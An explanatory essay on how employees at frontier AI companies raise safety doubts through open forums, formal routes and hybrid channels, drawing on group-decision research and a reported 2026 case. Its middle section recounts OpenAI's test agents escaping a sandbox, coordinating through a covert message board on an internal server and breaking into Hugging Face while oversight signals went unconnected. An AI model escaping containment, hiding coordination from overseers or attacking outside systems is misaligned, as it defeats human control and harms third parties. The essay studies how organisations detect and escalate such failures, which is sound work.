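# Open company-wide forums and formal escalation routes for raising technical risk

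## What an open forum and a formal route do with a safety doubt

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Technical risk at these companies is the chance that a model will do harm, or that its tests and safeguards will fail. The employees who run the tests, read the logs and write the filters are well placed to notice the signs early. A *safety doubt* is an employee's belief, held with any degree of confidence, that a model, test or safeguard may cause harm or fail.

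An employee with a safety doubt can raise it in an *open forum*, which is an internal channel, document or meeting where any employee can raise a matter and all or most employees can see it. The employee can also use a *formal route*, a defined path by which a concern goes to named people who must record, review and answer it. The power to stop, change or approve the work may belong to a different person or body, the *decision owner*.

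Some doubts begin with an odd test result, such as network traffic that should not be there. In a 2026 letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office asked, for the second time, whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound traffic in certain test environments before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. Other doubts concern a weak safeguard, like the lapse that The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Staff may also think a launch is premature. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. What a channel can do with a doubt depends partly on its type, because an engineer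 can often settle a question about stray traffic in an afternoon, while no single fact will settle whether a launch is premature.

### One engineer's doubt

Suppose an engineer is testing an AI agent, a model that can run commands and use software by itself. The agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the company's other machines. Reading the log the next morning, the engineer finds that the agent sent a request to an internal server that stores software packages, and that the server replied, though it should have been unreachable. The engineer can't tell from the log alone whether someone made a mistake in a network rule, the log is wrong, or the agent looked for a way out and found one. If the agent found a way out, every result from that sandbox is suspect, and so is the plan to launch the model in two weeks.

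The worst reading is plausible. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) described the alarm among AI researchers after OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If the agent is still running, the engineer should stop it before writing to anyone.

The obvious next step is to ask the colleague who built the sandbox, or a manager. Most safety doubts probably start this way, outside both the forum and the formal route, and many rightly end there because the colleague knows the harmless explanation. OpenAI (2026) steers staff towards ordinary working discussion first in its Raising Concerns Policy, reasoning that judging a safety concern can take a lot of context. Staff also discuss broader worries privately. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly over the dangers of AI, one employee wrote in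 a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to The Irish Times. The newspaper also found that researchers at several companies were talking in encrypted chats and at private dinners.

Talking to a colleague is quick and commits nobody to anything, but so much depends on whom the engineer happens to ask. If the colleague looks at the log, finds it odd and guesses that it isn't a problem, the matter could easily stop there, and nobody outside the conversation would know it had happened.

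The engineer is still uneasy, so they post the log lines in a company-wide channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, and ask whether anyone can explain them. Every employee can now see the doubt, but in practice only those who read the channel that day will. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, recalled that "everything, and I mean everything, runs on Slack" there, and warned that anyone who is not organised will find it very distracting, as Windows Central reported in *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*.

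Any reader can add to the post, including people the engineer who wrote it would not have known to ask. A network engineer replies that somebody changed a firewall rule on Tuesday. A tester on another team has seen the same server name in a different log. Someone else knows that the server holds passwords as well as packages, which makes the problem more serious.

Nobody has to answer a safety doubt posted on an open forum. It may get many replies within an hour or none at all. The post stays on record for as long as the company keeps its messages, but it has no owner and no conclusion, so a colleague who finds it six months later may be unable to tell whether anyone fixed the problem. The post also doesn't stop a launch unless the decision owner reads it, or hears about it from someone else, and chooses to act.

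Senior people do sometimes respond in open forums. Gupta's *‘Argue with Dario’* recounts a story that Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasarala, told on a podcast. An employee disliked a remark that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made at a staff meeting, and posted a complaint in Amodei's own Slack channel, which set off a large debate. Avasarala was describing his own employer, and the complaint was about how Amodei had phrased something, so the story is weak evidence of how people would respond to a doubt about a sandbox two weeks before a launch.

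Suppose the engineer files a report through the formal route instead. Only the recipient and the experts the recipient consults will see it, and they decide who else contributes. If they think to ask the network team, they will learn about the change to the firewall rule; otherwise they may not.

A formal route gives the engineer a person who has to deal with the report. Anthropic, for example, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In the July 2026 version, the company commits to letting staff report possible noncompliance, by name or anonymously. Staff can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, document the report and the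 findings, and update its board every quarter.

Recipients of a report differ in their power to stop the work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions, so a report to that officer reaches someone closely involved in deciding whether to hold a launch. But an engineer might reasonably wonder whether an officer who has approved a model will judge a complaint about it impartially. A second recipient offers some protection against bias.

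Unlike the forum, the formal route is also limited to certain kinds of concern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes that Anthropic's published noncompliance policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to separate policies, which were not public when AIWI wrote. A stray request to a package server is not obviously a breach of anything. The engineer could post in the forum simply because something looks odd, but before using the formal route would have to work out which commitment, if any, the faulty sandbox had broken.

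### The channels side by side

The table shows how each channel usually works. Companies differ, and leaders can change several of these features by making and keeping a promise.

| | Talk with a colleague or manager | Open forum | Formal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | One or two people | All or most employees in principle; in practice, those who read the channel | A named recipient and the experts the recipient consults |
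| Identity of the speaker | Known to the listener | Usually visible to everyone | Known to the recipient, or hidden where the company accepts anonymous reports |
| Evidence expected | A hunch will do | A log extract and a question will do | Enough to investigate: dates, systems, documents, sometimes the rule at issue |
| Duty to reply | Courtesy, or a manager's ordinary duties | None, unless leaders have promised to answer | The recipient must review and answer |
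| Power to decide | Rarely, unless the manager owns the decision | None in the forum itself | Sometimes the recipient's own; otherwise the recipient passes the matter to the decision owner |
| Confidentiality | Informal, resting on trust | Low, since every reader can copy the post | High, with access for those who need to know |
| Speed | Minutes | Minutes or hours to a first reply; no date for a resolution | Often days or weeks; a deadline only if the company sets one |

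The row on identity makes the formal route look a little better than it is. If only three people can read the logs from that sandbox, an anonymous report about them is barely anonymous. The duty to reply is also weaker than it may look, because a recipient can fully meet it by explaining that the launch will go ahead.

### Forms in between

Companies also run channels that combine features of both. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists a general forum where staff can share concerns and suggest safety improvements, an emergency alerting system for harmful uses of its services, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its safety commitments. It does not say there who can read the forum, so the forum could fall anywhere between the two definitions.

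Employees can submit anonymous questions at staff meetings, which lets them raise a doubt before the whole company without being named. An executive then answers, or visibly declines to, in front of everyone. Some developers meet often enough for this. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) relays a Washington Post account that Amodei holds all-hands talks twice a month. The engineer could ask whether any test agent has reached a system outside its sandbox this month. But it is hard to examine a log in a meeting, and an executive can truthfully reply that a team will look into it.

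The design of such a channel seems to affect whether employees speak up. Ellmer and Reichel (2021), in *Mind the channel!*, studied three organisations whose staff could answer short periodic surveys and comment in an anonymous mini-forum. Managers' reactions influenced whether employees spoke up, but so did the channel's features, regardless of what managers did. Visible comments, anonymity, regular replies and managers who had to account for themselves all encouraged people to speak. The study is small and qualitative, so it can suggest which features to try but cannot show how large their effects would be at an AI developer.

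Internal review of a draft risk assessment comes closer to joining the two channels, because comments from many people reach the decision-makers when they decide. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. Its own experts write the draft, and the company then asks for internal feedback on weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the feedback with the report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. After they approve it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, also receive the report and feedback. If the draft included a claim that test agents cannot reach internal systems, the engineer could submit a log that contradicts it.

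It is less clear how many people can comment on the draft. The policy doesn't promise to show it to every employee. It does commit to how many employees receive the final report, but Anthropic narrowed that commitment in July 2026. The unredacted report previously went to all staff with regular clearance. Now at least 200 employees receive it, and the larger group gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material.

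Anthropic has also tried using everyday discussion in a risk assessment without waiting for anyone to comment. The Next Web reported that the company gave one of its models, Mythos 5, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and had it check whether a draft report misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The check took 24 minutes and could, in principle, find a forgotten thread about a package server. The model's review opened with a disclosure of a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's work.

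Risk assessors can use staff surveys to ask many people the same questions. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied on one to judge how far its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the survey covered 16 staff members and its results were little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. A larger and better survey would not have helped the engineer much either, since people can only answer the questions its designers thought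 to ask, and few designers would think to ask about package servers.

A restricted expert channel gives a smaller group access to details that the company will not show everyone. When Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it withheld some passages from the public but made them available to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to its technical employees more broadly. In such a channel, the engineer could post the complete log, including exactly how the agent got through, without revealing the method to the whole company. The drawback is that the network engineer who knows about the firewall rule may not be a member.

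With two weeks left before the launch, the engineer has to choose where to take the log, and somebody at the company has to decide which of these channels should exist and who must watch them. Both choices depend on what an open forum and a formal route can each do with a safety doubt that the other cannot, and on the drawbacks of each.

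## Putting together what different teams know

The engineer's log contains one fact about the sandbox, and three colleagues know the others. Each person, seeing only their own fact, could reasonably go back to work. Psychologists call this kind of problem a *hidden profile*, meaning that people can find the right answer only by combining what they each know.

An open forum gives teams a place to combine what they know, which is probably the best argument for having one. But four decades of experiments suggest that groups are bad at pooling facts, even when everyone is in the same room and wants the right answer.

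### How groups overlook what one member knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students to read about three invented candidates for student body president and then choose one in groups of four. They made Candidate A the best, with eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while each rival had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In 18 groups, every member read the complete profiles. In the other 38, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, along with a flattering selection of facts about at least one rival. Together, the four members still had the complete profiles, and the researchers warned them that their information might differ.

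Of the fully informed groups, 83% chose Candidate A, compared with 18% (seven of 38) of the groups whose facts were split among members. Discussion hardly helped the groups with split facts. In those whose facts favoured Candidate B, 25% of members preferred A before the discussion and 20% afterwards, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. In all seven groups that chose A, at least two members had favoured A from the start.

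Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when everyone had all the facts, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Tausczik and Huang, in *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, note that the same meta-analysis found no significant difference between groups that met face to face and groups that typed. Moving a discussion to Slack therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself.

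Part of the explanation is probability. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance. Members also tend to repeat the facts they have in common, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*. In a thread about the sandbox, twenty people might discuss the launch date, because they all know it, while nobody mentions the firewall.

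In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), three-person groups had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

Yet people can miss the answer even when they have every fact. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people some facts about job candidates, then a written record of a group discussion that included all the facts. People who had started with misleading facts hardly ever found the right candidate. They seem to have judged the new facts by how well these fitted the view they already held. Similarly, an engineer who has decided that the stray request was a logging error could read three contrary replies and explain each one away.

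Tausczik and Huang ran the experiment that most resembles a company forum. They put 836 people into 55 online groups of 4, 8, 16 or 32, and let them join and leave a threaded discussion freely. Each person received eight of sixteen facts about four job candidates. Groups of four mentioned 38% of the facts on average, and groups of 32 mentioned 95%. But only 21% of participants gave the right answer, and people in groups of eight were right most often. Even in the groups of 32 that mentioned more than three quarters of the less widely known facts, only 25% of members answered correctly. Larger groups found it harder to agree, and many of their members left before all the facts had been shared.

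The participants were strangers earning $1.50 and a possible bonus for about ten minutes' work, so engineers worried about a launch might well do better. But the experiment's design favored large groups, because a quarter of the members knew each of the rarer facts. In a group of 32, eight people could raise such a fact, while at a company only one person may have read the log. The results suggest that a large forum will be better at collecting facts than at drawing a conclusion from them.

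### Three weak signs

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can show how much it matters whether anyone combines what different teams have noticed. Suppose that, judging from past tests, there is a 1% chance that an agent has found a way out of a particular sandbox. Three teams each notice one sign of trouble. The network team sees unexplained traffic, the evaluation team sees a suspiciously good score, and the infrastructure team finds an account that nobody remembers creating. Each sign appears in 60% of the tests where an agent has got out and in 10% of those where it hasn't. Each sign is therefore six times as likely if the agent has got out, and this figure is called its *likelihood ratio*.

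To apply the rule, a team multiplies the odds it gave before seeing the sign by the likelihood ratio. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99.

| Signs combined | Odds that an agent has got out | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 6 to 99 | About 6% |
| Two | 36 to 99 | About 27% |
| All three | 216 to 99 | About 69% |

If the company sets its threshold for stopping a test at any probability between 6% and 69%, each team on its own will carry on, while anyone who knew all three signs would stop. The company could lower the threshold so that a single sign is enough, but then each team would halt about one test in ten, and around 94% of those halts would be false alarms.

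The teams can talk to each other and still miss the danger. If each of them posts "about a 6% chance, probably nothing", a reader sees three teams agreeing on 6% and has no obvious reason to think the chance is 69%. To work that out, the reader needs to know what each team saw.

The multiplication works only if the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether or not the agent has escaped, seeing one sign doesn't make another more likely. Someone has to check where each sign came from, because if a single faulty logging tool produced all three, they are worth no more than one sign and the probability is still about 6%.

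A search that finds nothing is also evidence. Suppose a fourth team looked for an equally good sign and didn't find it. That result is 40% likely if the agent has got out and 90% likely if it hasn't, so the probability falls from 69% to about 49%. People rarely post that they found nothing, and a forum that collects only alarming signs will make the danger look greater than it is.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

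In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took about eight weeks to connect a set of real warning signs. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. Since May, agents had been leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, which grew into an improvised message board. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to the test.

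OpenAI later described the sequence of events in a technical report. The report is the company's account of its own failure, although OpenAI hired outside advisers to validate key findings.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team that OpenAI does not name | An agent was using the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say whom the team told, if anyone |
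| June 27 | Responders to a security alert | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server as a message board and as a stepping stone to other systems | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5–6 | Responders to an outage of the same server | Someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it | They rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to its supplier; the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board; cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
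| July 17 | OpenAI staff who had learned of Hugging Face's public disclosure | An attacker had got into Hugging Face | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data |
| July 19 | Responders to a new security alert | Unusual activity came from an ExploitGym run, with no apparent link to Hugging Face | They began stopping the runs |
| July 20 | Responders at OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same credentials and the same outside account appeared in both investigations | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably involved |

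The responders on June 27 correctly identified the message board, but eight days later the leaders of the incident response didn't know it existed. This crucial fact hadn't reached them from the on-call staff, so a hidden profile can arise within incident response as well as between distant teams.

This may have affected the repair. Someone who knew only that an intruder had taken over a server could treat this as a software flaw, fix it and restart the tests. If they had also known that the agents were exchanging information, and that agents had already reached the internet in May, they might have asked whether the agents would look for another way out. On July 8, the day after the tests resumed, agents found one and started a new message board. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

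Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16 was, in effect, a post that anyone could read. OpenAI followed up within a day but asked the wrong question, because nobody there yet had a reason to suspect the company's own agents. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. Each company had part of the answer, and they solved the problem in a day once they had names to match.

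### Would an open forum have helped?

An open company-wide forum might have helped the teams combine what they knew. If the team in May had posted the server's name and what it saw, the responders on June 27 could have found that earlier sighting and learned that agents had reached the internet. If the responders had then added their own findings to the thread, the leaders dealing with the July outage could have read both accounts in one place.

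But OpenAI's account shows only that people failed to connect the signals, not whether anyone posted about the message board internally. A former engineer said that nearly everything at OpenAI ran on Slack, so there may have been a post that nobody remembered. If there wasn't, a post would have helped only if a reader saw why it mattered. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a common problem in training and testing, so a note in May about one agent using a server oddly could easily have looked like many others.

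The June 27 decision is even harder to reconcile with the case for a forum. The responders knew that agents were communicating through the server and using it to reach other systems, and the on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. Another fact might have changed their minds, but it is at least as likely that they needed a rule about when to stop.

OpenAI now plans to write rules of this kind, alongside tighter security, closer monitoring and changes to how it trains its models. The rules will define which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must respond and who can pause the work. They will cover what employees notice as well as automated alerts. None of these measures depends on an open forum. A forum could have shortened those eight weeks, but only if people had read the posts and someone with authority to stop the tests had acted on them.

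### When the first replies settle the thread

Even a post that people read can mislead them. Suppose the team in May had posted its observation, and the first two replies had called it ordinary test noise. A third reader with a worrying log might decide that two colleagues probably know better, and reply "agreed". If later readers reason the same way, the thread becomes an *information cascade*, in which people follow earlier visible opinions instead of their own evidence.

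Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often this produces the wrong answer. Their simplest model has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. People choose one after another. Each person has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer with probability *p*, and can see what earlier people chose but not why. Anyone who finds the two answers equally likely flips a coin.

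The first person follows their own evidence. If the second person's evidence agrees with the first person's choice, they make the same choice; if it conflicts, the evidence is balanced and they flip a coin. Once the first two choices match, the third person should follow them whatever their own evidence suggests, because the two choices together outweigh it. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from the third choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after them. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the third person.

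In the long run, the chance that the sequence settles on the right answer is

*p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

With *p* at 70%, this is 1.19 divided by 1.58, or about 75%. The cascade starts quickly. After two people, there is a 59.5% chance of a correct cascade, a 19.5% chance of a wrong one and a 21% chance of neither. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has started is about 0.04%.

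Now suppose that 11 people with the same 70% accuracy write down their answers without seeing anyone else's. The majority will be right about 92% of the time, which is 22 percentage points better than one person alone. A long sequence of answers that everyone can see adds only five points.

The model simplifies real threads, where colleagues differ in expertise and usually give at least some reasons, and where a stubborn engineer may trust their own log over any number of replies. The 92% is also optimistic, because 11 people who all look at the same dashboard will tend to make the same mistake. Still, when fifteen people reply "looks fine", only two of them may have formed their own opinion, with the other thirteen following them.

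If people in the model can see the earlier evidence as well as the earlier choices, each new piece adds to what everybody knows, and enough contrary evidence will correct an early mistake. The eleventh person would then have all 11 pieces of evidence and would be right about 92% of the time, even though people still spoke in turn. Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that a small amount of new public information can overturn a cascade, because the cascade rests on so little evidence. It can therefore be worth posting a log that contradicts the prevailing view, even in a thread that seems settled.

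Independent votes are not enough on their own. In the example of the three weak signs, each team could independently put the risk at 6% and vote to carry on. The vote would be unanimous, even though the three signs together imply a 69% chance that an agent had got out.

### Asking for evidence before opinions

A good thread starts with an observation. An engineer could write that at 02:14 the agent requested a file from the package server and received a reply, that the server should have been unreachable, and that nobody has yet checked the network rules. Colleagues can compare those details with their own logs. "I think the sandbox is broken" gives them much less to check and encourages them to take sides. The engineer can add an interpretation lower down, labelled as a guess.

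The post should also ask a question that has a definite answer, such as which other logs show the same server name. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* raises the possibility that groups overlook fewer of the facts that only some members know when they believe a task has a demonstrably correct answer. The question of whether a launch is premature has no such answer, but people can often break it into smaller questions that do, such as whether any test agent has reached the internet since the last change to the sandbox.

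If the network engineer has a factual explanation for the traffic that fits in one line, they should post it publicly straight away. For a question of judgement, such as how likely it is that the agent was looking for a way out, whoever runs the thread should first ask people on the relevant teams separately what they have seen, even if that is nothing, and how likely they think the worst explanation is. Everyone then sees all the answers at the same time. This private round takes time, so it should have a deadline of hours rather than days, and staff should stop anything dangerous before the round begins.

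It is better to show the individual answers than their average. If five people put the risk at 5% and one puts it at 60%, the average is about 14%, which hides the person the others most need to question. Some evidence suggests that disagreement helps. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 three-person groups and found that those whose members disagreed before the discussion made better decisions. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit in a smaller experiment. When the facts given to members split their support between two weaker candidates, groups chose the best candidate 12% of the time, compared with 24% when the facts favoured one of the weaker candidates. That difference could easily be chance.

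Once teams have shared their facts, a small group should work out what those facts mean. Tausczik and Huang's results suggest about eight people, though only two of their eight-person groups pooled most of the less widely known facts, so the number is a rough guide. Ideally the group includes someone from each team that contributed a sign. Its members check whether the signs share a cause, combine those that don't, post their reasoning in the thread and take the result to the decision owner. A company can't do this for every odd log line, so somebody has to sort the posts by seriousness.

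Other teams must be able to find the thread months later. What one team calls a message board another may call stray files, so posts and incident records should include the dates and the exact names of the server, the model and the test. If a log would show readers how to repeat an attack, the public entry can give the names and point to a restricted record. Before closing an alert, staff should search for those names and link to what they find. On June 27, a search for the package server might have led the on-call staff to the sighting in May, if someone had written it down where they could look.

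## Showing that a worry is shared and answering it in public

Suppose the engineer's colleagues have pooled their facts about the sandbox and still disagree about whether to launch in two weeks. Several people think that is too early, but each has told only a friend or two and assumes that most of the company disagrees. People who believe they are alone in a worry often keep quiet about it, even if half the room shares it.

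An open forum can correct that mistake. When someone posts a doubt there, everyone can see it, and the replies show whether others share it. Leaders can then answer everyone who has the doubt at once.

### Why private messages are not enough

A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Take *p* to be the statement "many of us doubt that this launch is safe", and write E(*p*) for "everyone knows *p*". Then *p* is common knowledge if every statement in this endless list is true:

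E(*p*), E(E(*p*)), E(E(E(*p*))), …

The political scientist Michael Chwe, writing for CASBS, a social science research centre at Stanford, credits this definition to the philosopher David Lewis and the sociologist Morris Friedell in 1969. If only the first statement in the list is true, people have *mutual knowledge*. For example, if an employee messaged ten engineers separately to say that many colleagues doubt the launch, all ten would know it, but none would know whether the other nine did.

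The difference matters when people will act only if others act too. Chwe recalls that in the late 1980s, researchers studying collective action mostly focused on free riding, where people leave the effort to others. He argues that people also struggle to coordinate. An engineer may be willing to object to a launch alongside five colleagues, but first needs to know that those five share the doubt and also expect others to object with them.

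In his book *Rational Ritual* (2001), Chwe argues that public ceremonies solve this problem. Postrel, in *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, illustrates his argument with a presidential inauguration. Everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching too, and this matters more than what happens at the ceremony. A public announcement can have the same effect even when it tells people nothing new. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, a fact that every student in a group already knows becomes common knowledge when someone announces it to them together.

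A staff meeting can show employees that others share a safety doubt. If an executive tells the meeting that 40 people have questioned the launch, each listener learns the number and sees colleagues learn it too. If the executive sent the number to each employee separately, employees would learn as much about the launch but less about what their colleagues know.

Asking for replies doesn't fully close the gap, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 with his e-mail game. In a workplace version, Ana and Ben both gain if they object together to a launch that has a real problem. Anyone who objects alone, or when nothing is wrong, loses more than they could have gained. The chance of a problem is below 50%, and only Ana can see whether there is one. If there is, her computer automatically e-mails Ben's, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has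 a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Ana and Ben each see only how many messages their own computer has sent and received.

If Ben has received nothing, there is probably no problem, so he keeps quiet. If Ana's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation, either her message went missing (a 1% chance) or it arrived and Ben's confirmation went missing (a 0.99% chance). The chance that Ben received nothing and will keep quiet is therefore about 50.25%. Objecting alone would hurt Ana more than objecting together would help her, so she keeps quiet too. Ben faces the same odds when he has confirmed her message and heard nothing back. The reasoning repeats at every later step, so neither of them objects even after a hundred messages.

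Real colleagues don't reason like this, and most would speak up together after one or two confirmations. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas et al., 2014) describes experiments in which participants chose whether to attempt a risky joint action with a partner. More of them tried it when both partners had heard the payoffs over a loudspeaker than when a messenger had told both of them or when each had learned the payoffs separately. The stakes in a laboratory game are far lower than those of opposing an employer's launch, but the result suggests that people treat a public announcement differently. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) found that people treat events witnessed in public as common knowledge, so they don't have to work through the endless list.

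By this standard, a Slack post is worse than a meeting, because nobody can be sure who has read it. Replies and emoji reactions help by showing who has responded. A company can also survey staff anonymously about a safeguard and announce the results at a meeting, so everyone learns how many people share a doubt before anyone has to speak.

### One missing voice

People also differ in how many others must speak up before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's *threshold* as the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to a thread about a launch.

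Suppose ten employees all privately doubt the launch. Each has a different threshold, from 0 to 9, for how many posts they need to see before adding their own. The person with a threshold of 0 posts first, which prompts the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all ten have spoken. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would post, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two posts.

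| Thresholds of the ten employees | Where the chain stops | People who speak |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | It doesn't stop | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | After the first post, because everyone else needs at least two | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | After five posts, because everyone else needs at least six | 5 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Before it starts, because nobody will go first | 0 |

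The average threshold is 4.5 in the first group and 4.6 in the others, and all ten people in every group have the same doubt. A leader who concludes from the second thread that only one employee is worried would be wrong about the other nine. Granovetter made the same point with 100 people, where changing a single threshold from 1 to 2 reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

In the second group, only one more person has to speak to restart the chain. Suppose the manager asks the person with a threshold of 7 for their opinion, and they answer honestly in the thread. Two people have now spoken, so both people with a threshold of 2 join in, and soon all ten have spoken. A manager can't observe thresholds, but asking any of the nine silent people would have had the same result.

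Employees can get past the gap without a manager's help by signing a joint statement that stays hidden until five people have signed. In the second group, the people with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4 could all sign, since each would appear alongside four others. Once the statement is public, the person with a threshold of 5 joins, and the remaining four follow.

Chance can help too. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in thresholds. If each of the nine silent people in the second group has a 5% chance of speaking on any given day, regardless of what others do, there is a 37% chance that at least one speaks on the first day and about a 90% chance that at least one does within five days. Since old posts stay visible, one post is enough to bring in everybody else. But Macy and Evtushenko also examined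 how collective action can unexpectedly succeed when the group has only a weak interest in the outcome, so a long thread doesn't prove that people are deeply worried.

Wide agreement that a launch is dangerous doesn't prove that it is. The tenth person to agree may not have seen any logs that the first nine hadn't, and some people may post mainly to be seen holding a view. Leaders can take the number of voices as a sign that they owe staff an answer, but they still need evidence to decide what that answer should be.

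### The Pacing letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation

Bloomberg (2026) reported that more than 1,000 employees across the major AI companies signed a petition in late July 2026 for a mechanism to slow AI development, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The petition, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", displayed its signature count.

A visible count suits people who will sign only after many others have. Someone who would never be the tenth to sign might be comfortable as the 500th, and can see when that point comes. But an engineer can't learn from the total alone how many people on their own team signed. The count also measures support for slowing the whole field, not doubts about a particular sandbox.

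Six weeks later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligent AI. His comments drew more than 150 million views, according to Bloomberg. In a staff group chat, one Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had said what they had all been saying, and added, "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and called that a good thing.

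Other researchers then spoke publicly under their own names, according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times. On the day Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow down. That Friday, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Six people told The New York Times that some AI workers were also urging top executives to pause development.

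The threshold model could explain this sequence. Coxon went first, his post reached almost everyone in the field, and people who had been unwilling to speak up alone no longer had to. Connor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, gave a similar account, saying that people had been scared of seeming too alarmist and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". However, Leahy lobbies for AI regulation, and he was describing other people's motives.

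The reports show only that others spoke after Coxon did, and the attack on Hugging Face could have alarmed each of them independently. Nine people told The New York Times that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already gathered to discuss what to do about the attack. To credit Coxon with the change, one would need to know whether those who spoke in September had held the same views earlier and kept quiet because they thought too few others would join them.

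The group chat complicates the explanation because its members could already read one another's messages. The worry was probably close to common knowledge among them before Coxon resigned, and he mainly made it known to executives, colleagues outside the chat and the public. It is also unclear how many people "we've all" covered. Employees tend to join such a chat because they share the worry, so fifty alarmed people could easily think the whole company agrees with them. A company that wants to know how widely staff share a doubt has to ask everyone, including the people who never post.

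An internal forum might have brought the discussion to Anthropic's leaders sooner, but it might not have kept Coxon. He described his decision as the end of a gradual emotional process, and he objected to the race itself, which no single company can stop.

### When everyone leaves it to someone else

A problem can go unreported even when everyone knows about it, because each person expects someone else to report it. Psychologists call this the *bystander effect*, after the way people in a crowd may fail to help a stranger in trouble.

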